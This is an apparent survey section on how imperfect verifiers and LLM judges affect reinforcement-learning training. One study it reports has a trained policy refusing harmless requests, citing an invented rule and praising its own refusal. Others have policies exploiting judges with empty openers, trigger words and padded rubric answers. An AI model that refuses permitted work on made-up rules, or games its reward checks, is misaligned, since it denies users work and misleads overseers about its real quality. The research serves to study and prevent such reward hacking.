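A language model judge can fail even at the seemingly easy task of comparing a response with a stored answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each response with the reference answer. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with the same short heading, of the kind that comes before a solution, and nearly all the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

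The researchers then tested other judges with ten responses that contained no answer. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were opening phrases in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses across five sets of reasoning questions. The last column shows each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

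| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

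Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched human judgments almost as well as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. Testing it only on ordinary answers would not have revealed this failure.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the best balance of accuracy and resistance to empty responses, and acceptance of such responses rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. Deleting the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance of empty responses on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, which supports this explanation. The deletion helped much less on a set of open-ended questions (62.3% to 50.1%), where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

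The last row of the table shows a judge that the researchers retrained. They took 20,000 questions, had a model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these examples mixed with 160,000 ordinary ones. None of the ten test responses was in the training data, and accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed.

Most of the improvement, though, probably came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same starting model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, already had an average acceptance rate of 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the new judge. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier had also looked better on fixed tests before a policy learned to exploit it, so a near-zero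 acceptance rate on ten known triggers is only a minimum requirement for a training judge.

### Judging without a reference answer

A judge with no reference answer can accept wrong answers that look entirely normal. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers and then train on its preferences. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked the answers against a key that the judge never saw. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, the judge's overestimate did not grow and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

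The accepted wrong answers were short and well organized but contained arithmetic errors. In the least severe of three runs, a panel of other judge models from three developers also unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful left it accepting 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing lowered that to 1.2%, even though the response was in view the whole time. A judge that truly works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

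share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

This judge could solve 93% of the problems, so the rate should have been at most 7% if it had recomputed each answer. The actual rate was 71.9%, which means the judge was copying from the response while supposedly recomputing. Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the response. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve either.

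A judge that solves the problem first is in effect writing its own reference answer, so it must be able to solve the problem, and the final answer must be one that a program can match. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs. Committing to a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate of the pass rate from 38 points to 23, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. This is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues suspect about large judges. Solving the problem helps only if the judge then compares its solution with the response. If a reference answer already exists, having the judge solve the problem again only adds a chance of error.

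Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges without reference answers in ordinary GRPO training, again on GSM8K. The reward depended on how much more probability the judge gave to "Yes" than to "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. In one solution the judge accepted, the only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28, the numbers of pictures three children had drawn, to get 31 instead of 41.

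The table gives results for a policy with half a billion parameters that started at 33% accuracy on unseen problems. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge passed 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
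| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Judges that were initially more accurate were generally fooled less severely. The three largest judges in the table differ widely despite being nearly the same size. Some researchers expect the gap in ability between judge and policy to matter most. Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance were evidence against that view, but twelve pairings of judge and policy were too few to tell whether the judge's initial accuracy or the gap better explains the results.

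None of the twelve pairings raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 5.4 points for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, so the problem there was the judges. The smallest policy's results alone don't show that the judges failed, because correct rewards didn't produce a clear gain for it either.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

For each criterion k in a rubric, the judge returns s_k, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. The usual reward, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives it, is a weighted average:

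reward = (w_1 s_1 + … + w_K s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Each weight w_k sets how much its criterion counts. Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. A response that avoids a fault then earns the absolute value of that fault's weight, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

Suppose someone asks about a sprained ankle. The rubric gives an answer 3 points for recommending rest and ice, and 5 for naming the signs that call for an X-ray. A second version of the rubric also subtracts 4 points for recommending an unsafe dose of painkillers.

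| Response | Reward, positive criteria only | Reward with the −4 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Covers both points, safe dose | 8/8 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| Covers both points, unsafe dose | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Rest and ice only, no dose | 3/8 = 0.38 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Empty | 0/8 = 0.00 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Without the negative criterion, the unsafe dose doesn't lower the reward, however good the judge is. With it, the dangerous response still scores higher than the harmless incomplete one, and an empty response gets a third of the reward because it contains nothing unsafe. The judge can also make mistakes. If the third response says "see a doctor if it gets worse" and the judge counts that as naming the signs, its reward rises to 1.00 with or without the negative criterion.

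How a rubric is written also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that tested policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on criteria written by physicians. Policies scored 35.9 when their training rubrics were written with reference answers and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Gupta and Joshi also cite a judge that graded responses using checklists. It produced better policies than specialized reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test of reward models.

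### A weak judge and an incomplete rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI aimed to separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

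A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92.1% of criteria in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. If the policy gains credit for 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 13, the rate is 65%.

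| Run | Rate at the start | Rate later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63% | 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | between 15% and 21% | no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | between 19% and 28% | no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel judged that about two-thirds of what the policy was newly learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. The weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge, so the effect wasn't limited to a small policy.

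The weaker judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. It gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion with several requirements, only implied the required point, or discussed a related topic without making the specific claim. The strong judge made these mistakes about a seventh as often, in nearly the same proportions. Criteria that ask for a single explicit fact might therefore help with either judge, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

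They also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run.

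But the panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of responses marked by medical experts, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 for agreement with the experts, and the strong training judge scored 80.2. When the panel rejects a credit that the strong judge gave, it isn't obvious which is right, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's error. Panel error is less likely to explain the trend under the weak judge, especially since HealthBench scores fell as well.

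To test for faults in the rubric itself, the researchers compared the policy's responses before and after it was trained with the strong medical judge. Panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

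The likely cause is the same as in the ankle example. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should include, and under 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Longer responses that mention more topics meet more of the inclusion criteria, and their extra false claims lower their scores only slightly. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations, and nobody has yet rerun the experiment with different weights.

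A better judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. Overall quality in science fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. The 78.4% preference for the original policy also depends on the prompt. For judging without the rubric, the researchers told the models to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate response to a longer one with several errors. This is sensible for medical advice, but a different instruction might have produced a smaller preference.

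### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons at length before scoring might catch more of these errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests such as writing tasks. They treated gpt-oss-120b, the "gold judge", as ground truth and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and scored the results with the gold judge.

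Every policy trained against a small judge that gave a score directly ended up with rising rewards from that judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Using a larger judge, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall.

Other judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning before scoring. Policies trained against them also scored well with the gold judge, with a steep rise after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them and praised its own refusal. The gold judge still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

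The outputs also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, this policy scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The two Qwen policies scored lower, so training does not always produce such a strategy.

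Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set gave little hint of what would happen in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (out of 100) | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rise |
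| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rise |

The policy seems to have fooled the gold judge because the training judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning. A judge trained on that reasoning may also miss the same flaws, and a policy trained against the copy learns to exploit them. Liu, Yu and colleagues correctly present the copied reasoning as a condition for strong results under the gold judge, but those results were high scores for outputs that didn't deserve them. If the training judge learned from the evaluation judge, a developer should expect the two to share weaknesses. Using an unrelated judge isn't enough, because GPT-4.1 was fooled as well, so somebody has to read the outputs.

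### Limiting what the judge decides

When an agent's work is graded, a program can do some of the checking instead of an LLM judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built at Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks only the actions that change something, not how the agent looks for information. If the task is to email a contact, a program compares the recipient with the stored answer, and an LLM judge grades only the wording of the message. Other rules check that actions happen in the right order and, where it matters, on time.

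On 450 hand-labelled attempts, this combined verifier agreed with people 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judge that marked the whole attempt. Of the attempts the LLM judge accepted, only 53% were correct, compared with 99% for the combined verifier. A persuasive message no longer makes up for sending it to the wrong person, but a policy could still write text that fools the judge, so Froger and colleagues added checks against this kind of hacking.

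### Critics and the faults they report

A critic must describe what is wrong with an answer, which gives the developer something to check. It can miss a real fault or invent one. When its critique is used as a reward, a missed fault is a false positive, and an invented fault can turn a right answer into a false negative.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early critic model, trained to write critiques of code so that human reviewers would catch more bugs. Reviewers could look at the code and dismiss any bug the model had invented. In a training run with millions of verdicts, nobody reads the critiques, so they must be checked some other way.

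Generative verifiers, from a 2024 paper by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper found that this reasoning, combined with a majority vote over several attempts, makes verdicts more accurate when there is no reference answer. Voting works best against random errors. If five independent analyses each miss a fault 30% of the time, the majority misses it about 16% of the time, but voting can't correct an error that all five share.

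Neither written reasoning nor voting checks whether a reported fault exists, and they were an unreliable defence in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. When the judges had a reference answer, adding written reasoning and a vote of five lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Invented faults are especially troublesome when grading mathematical proofs, because a critic can correctly give a bad proof a low grade but for a made-up reason. A reward based only on accurate grades would reinforce that critique. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds a second check, which it calls meta-verification, of whether the faults reported by the proof verifier are real. According to the paper, this greatly reduces invented faults.

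Meta-verification examines only the faults the verifier reports, so a gap in the proof that the verifier overlooked can still get through. To keep the verifier from falling behind the model that writes the proofs, *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses more computation to label harder-to-verify proofs without human help, then trains the verifier on those labels. It also rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems before it submits a proof. All of these checks still depend on language models, unlike Lean's check of a formal proof.

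*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside check instead. It treats a long answer as correct only if it meets every relevant criterion, so the answer's reward should be its lowest mark on any of them. Checking every criterion takes a lot of work, so RLAC trains a critic to name one that the answer probably fails, and a separate validator checks that one. For a biography, the critic picks out a claim as probably false, and the validator looks it up in Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. If the claim is true or doesn't appear in the biography, the critic gets 0 and the writer gets 1.

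The critic therefore never gains reward by inventing a fault. If it misses a real one, a flawed biography can earn full reward, and continuing to train the critic on the writer's latest output guards against this. The critic has to be much better than chance. After training, the biographies contained about 27 claims each, 3 of them false, so a claim picked at random would be false only 11% of the time.

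The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactTune-FS checks every claim during training, and ArmoRM is a reward model that gives one score for the whole text.

| Training method | False claims per biography | True claims per biography | Share of claims that are true | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.97 | 22.51 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 8.92 | 23.31 | 72.3% | – |
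| FactTune-FS | 3.84 | 25.10 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 3.03 | 24.33 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC matched or slightly beat full checking with less than a fifth of the validator calls. This reduction in calls is a stronger result than the accuracy gain over FactTune-FS, which was small, came with slightly fewer true claims, and was measured on biographies of 50 people. Wu and colleagues used the same fact-checking tool as the validator in training and as the final measure, so any false claims that the tool accepts would count as successes in both. They also report that RLAC had the best average scores in their comparison on code, where the critic proposes a test case and a program runs it. They found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one.

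The method needs a validator that can check whether each of the critic's accusations is correct. The validator can look up a date of birth on Wikipedia, or run a program to see whether it crashes on an empty list. If the accusation is that an essay is unconvincing, the only validator may be another LLM judge, which the policy can learn to exploit.

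## Predicting what a verifier's errors will do to training

Every verifier makes mistakes, so a developer has to decide which ones to fix before training and which to leave. If the mistakes are random, the developer can predict their effect on training fairly well from a single number. But two verifiers that make equally many systematic mistakes can produce very different models, so the developer has to look at the mistakes themselves.

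### Random error and Youden's index

Youden's index J summarizes a verifier's errors in a single number, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. An exact verifier has J = 1. A verifier that tosses a coin or accepts everything has J = 0, and one with a negative J accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J enters the GRPO update.

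Take one question, and let p be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. The verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, so J = a − b. The average reward is

q = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A right answer earns a on average, which gives it an expected advantage of (a − q)/σ = Jp/σ. A wrong answer earns b on average, so its expected advantage is (b − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ. The difference between the two is

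advantage gap = J/σ

Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, and half the policy's answers are wrong. Then J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the average reward is 0.45, σ is 0.497, and the gap between right and wrong answers is 1.41. With an exact verifier, the average reward and σ are both 0.5, and the gap is 2.00. The errors therefore shrink the gap by about 30%.

The sign of J determines the direction of training. When J is above zero, right answers have a higher expected advantage than wrong ones, and wrong answers lose probability. When J is zero, the updates have no consistent direction, and when it is below zero, the policy gets steadily worse.

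Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipping the test suite's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
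| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Two rows have the same J but different results, and the formula explains why. At the start, about 87% of answers were wrong. If we treat all questions alike, the gap at that point was 1.56 for the verifier that rejected most right answers and 0.68 for the one that accepted most wrong answers. Random false positives therefore do more harm than random false negatives while the policy is weak, and the order reverses once it gets most questions right.

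### What "slower, not worse" assumes

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, random error changes how fast the policy learns but not its final performance. They estimate that the policy needs roughly twice as much training when the verifier's J is 0.5. Their theory predicts that runs with noisy verifiers eventually catch up, but the experiment didn't show this, because those runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

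The estimate of twice as much training is also optimistic late in training. According to the same equations, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² (where t is the number of steps) if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Halving the remaining error therefore takes twice as many steps with a verifier that sometimes rejects right answers, compared with 1.4 times as many with one that never does.

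The theory also needs the policy to answer correctly at least occasionally, since training can't amplify an answer that never appears. And it assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. A lower J weakens the reward's pull, so random error then lowers the final accuracy as well.

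The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the verifier treats all wrong answers to a question alike. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers at random, each gets an average reward of 0.1, against 1 for a right answer, and training gradually removes them. But the verifier might always accept one particular wrong answer, which makes up 10% of the policy's wrong answers, and reject the rest. J is still 0.9, but that answer gets the same reward as a right one, so the reward does not push the policy away from it.

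### Three experiments that seem to disagree

Three groups have deliberately put wrong rewards into training, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of rewards at random while training on mathematics. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH set) still rose by 67 points, only about 3 points less than without the noise. Flipping 40% of verdicts in each direction leaves J at 0.2, so the theory predicts improvement.

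Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of rollouts with a fixed probability. With clean rewards, the model's average score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. The score stayed within 0.01 of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, fell by 0.02 at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40% and above. They had only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, and the 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 0.029.

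Inverting the rewards for a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If that happens 20% of the time, each rollout's average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its clean value, so it keeps its sign. At a 10% rate, inverting single rollouts did more damage than inverting whole groups (a best score of 0.864 against 0.891), perhaps because it changes the ranking within the group, though the 0.864 is based on only two runs.

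Zhu and Kang corrupted the reference answers by taking questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered wrongly and using its wrong answers as the references. An earlier study had found that training on such a dataset worked almost as well as training on correct answers. When Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset, they found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were either right or too doubtful to keep. After they removed those answers, the trained model scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct references, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average training reward was far higher than with correct references, because it was rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make.

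| Experiment | What was wrong | On the next encounter with the question | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of rewards, flipped at random | – | About 3 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups, inverted | Drawn afresh | Under 1 point |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of reference answers | Same error | 1.5% |
| Zhu and Kang | 100% of reference answers | Same error | 8.5% to 10% |

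Much of the disagreement comes from whether an error persists. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, if the verifier rewarded the wrong programs for a question once, it would probably reward the right ones next time, whereas a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time. Suppose the policy answers such a question correctly half the time and gives the wrong reference answer 20% of the time. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so J for that question is −0.4, even if the average over the dataset is high.

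But a persistent error affects only the questions it occurs on. Zhu and Kang trained models with half the reference answers wrong and still came within 3% to 7% of the clean result, whereas inverting half of all groups at random would make J zero on every question. The experiments hardly conflict at low error rates, since a loss of 1.5% falls within Plesner and colleagues' interval. The experiments also used different models and tasks, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, which makes small losses hard to interpret.

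Real errors in human-written references also hurt training. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 questions in BIRD, a dataset that asks for database queries, and trained five models on each version. The models trained on the original version scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower. Adjusting the rewards for the overall error rate didn't reliably help, even on the mathematics problems where Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. Such an adjustment doesn't identify which questions have the wrong answers.

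Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with the real tests. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704. After that, the judge's reward kept rising while real performance fell. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. These are single runs, but the run with the smaller judge looks much more like a policy learning its judge's weaknesses than like random error.

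### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise perfect checker to measure the effect of each kind of error separately. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 new questions. Before training, accuracy was about 21% for Qwen and 16% for OLMo.

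| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
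| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives may only delay training if the policy can avoid them. The policy then learns more slowly but approaches the accuracy of a clean run. When a checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the policy first stopped using that format and then learned arithmetic normally. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated words that confused the language detector. Systematic false negatives do lasting harm when the policy cannot avoid them. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, for example, the policy will learn nothing about that subject.

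A plateau happens when the policy learns an easy way to get full reward on nearly every attempt. With the 10% tolerance, the checker was accepting almost all wrong answers by about step 50. Every rollout in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. The policy kept the arithmetic it had already learned.

In a collapse, the policy loses ability it had at the start. The two trigger words differ only in the habits they bring. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the front of an ordinary solution, while those rewarded for "python" began writing code they couldn't run for the sum and then made up its output.

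The pattern held across three seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but it depended on the checker being consistent. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't learn to produce them, and training was only slightly delayed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely.

### Conditional advantage

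To measure whether a trigger's habits help or hurt, Egashira and colleagues defined its conditional advantage. They take the outputs that contain the trigger, give each the advantage that an exact verifier would assign, and average:

C(t) = average oracle advantage of the outputs that contain trigger t

Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in three right rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If it appears in one right rollout and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.5.

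They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

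Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, common or rare, led to a plateau because they became more frequent along with the correct reasoning around them. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded away.

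The mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* suggests a reason for the fading. In it, when several answers to a question earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest. A response that always contains an accepted trigger earns the same reward as a right answer, so whichever of the two was rarer at the start tends to be crowded out.

This experiment doesn't show that rare triggers are safe. Its phrases all appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training, so even the "rare" ones turned up about 13 times in each batch of 256, and the runs lasted at most 300 steps. Egashira and colleagues also report a complete collapse that began with a very low false-positive rate. When the policy can't yet solve a question, a single response with the trigger may be the only one accepted, so it gets all the reinforcement. A rare trigger can therefore become common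 quickly while the policy is failing, provided it also works on other questions. A frequent trigger that accompanies sound reasoning does much less damage, although it adds far more to the error rate measured before training.

For an error to affect training, the policy must also be able to produce the output that triggers it. An error triggered by the word "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model because the model never wrote the word during training. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a narrow range, the policies had trouble producing answers of that length, and the error only delayed most runs.

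### A smaller error that did more harm

In a variant of the tolerance experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. If the right answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10%, the original checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, while a stricter one accepts either only 100 to 110 or only 90 to 100. The stricter checker makes fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

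The likely reason is that errors in both directions cancel out. If the check accepts answers from 90 to 110, a policy that aims for the middle of the range is still aiming for the right answer, 100. Narrowing the range to 100 to 110 moves the middle to 105, so the reward pulls the policy towards overestimating. A developer who tightens a check should therefore look at which wrong answers it still accepts.

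Even a symmetric tolerance can cause a collapse if the policy is already good. The instruction-tuned Qwen model could often get close to the right answer from the start, and its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except the smallest, one part in ten thousand.

### Using a correct check some of the time

An accurate check may be impractical to run on every rollout. Egashira and colleagues tried using one on only some training steps and the flawed checker on the rest. For errors that cause a plateau, using the accurate check on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For errors that cause a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

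The policies generally kept the trigger anyway. They learned to give correct answers that also contained it, which both checkers accepted. Once the flawed checker accepted every answer, its steps provided no training signal, so nearly all the learning came from the steps scored by the accurate checker. If those are one step in ten, a developer should expect the useful part of a 500-step run to be closer to 50 steps. The compute for the other 450 might be better used to run the accurate check more often.

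### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

Ordinary test suites contain messier mistakes than planted triggers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a preregistered experiment on such mistakes, with the main hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data existed. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

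The extra tests rejected about 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests. About half of the rejected programs were wrong, and the others failed because of faults in the extra tests and similar problems. The runs with the original tests collected 8.4 points more reward than the runs with the extra tests, but finished only 0.20 points behind them on unseen tasks (95% upper bound: 0.75 points).

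The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% early in training and 15.2% at the end, so the policy was not learning to exploit the weak tests. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. On the task where the tests accepted the most wrong programs over training, all 55 were different, which would be surprising if the policy had settled on a trick.

Two other small models gave similar results. In follow-up runs of 800 steps, the share of groups in which only faulty programs earned a reward didn't grow either. The evidence is reasonably strong for DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, but Llama-3.2-1B had too few runs to reliably detect a four-point rise, and they would have missed one about 63% of the time.

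This is the most reassuring result on natural false positives so far, but it comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. A stronger policy trained for longer might find weaknesses that these models couldn't.

### When questions share a mistake

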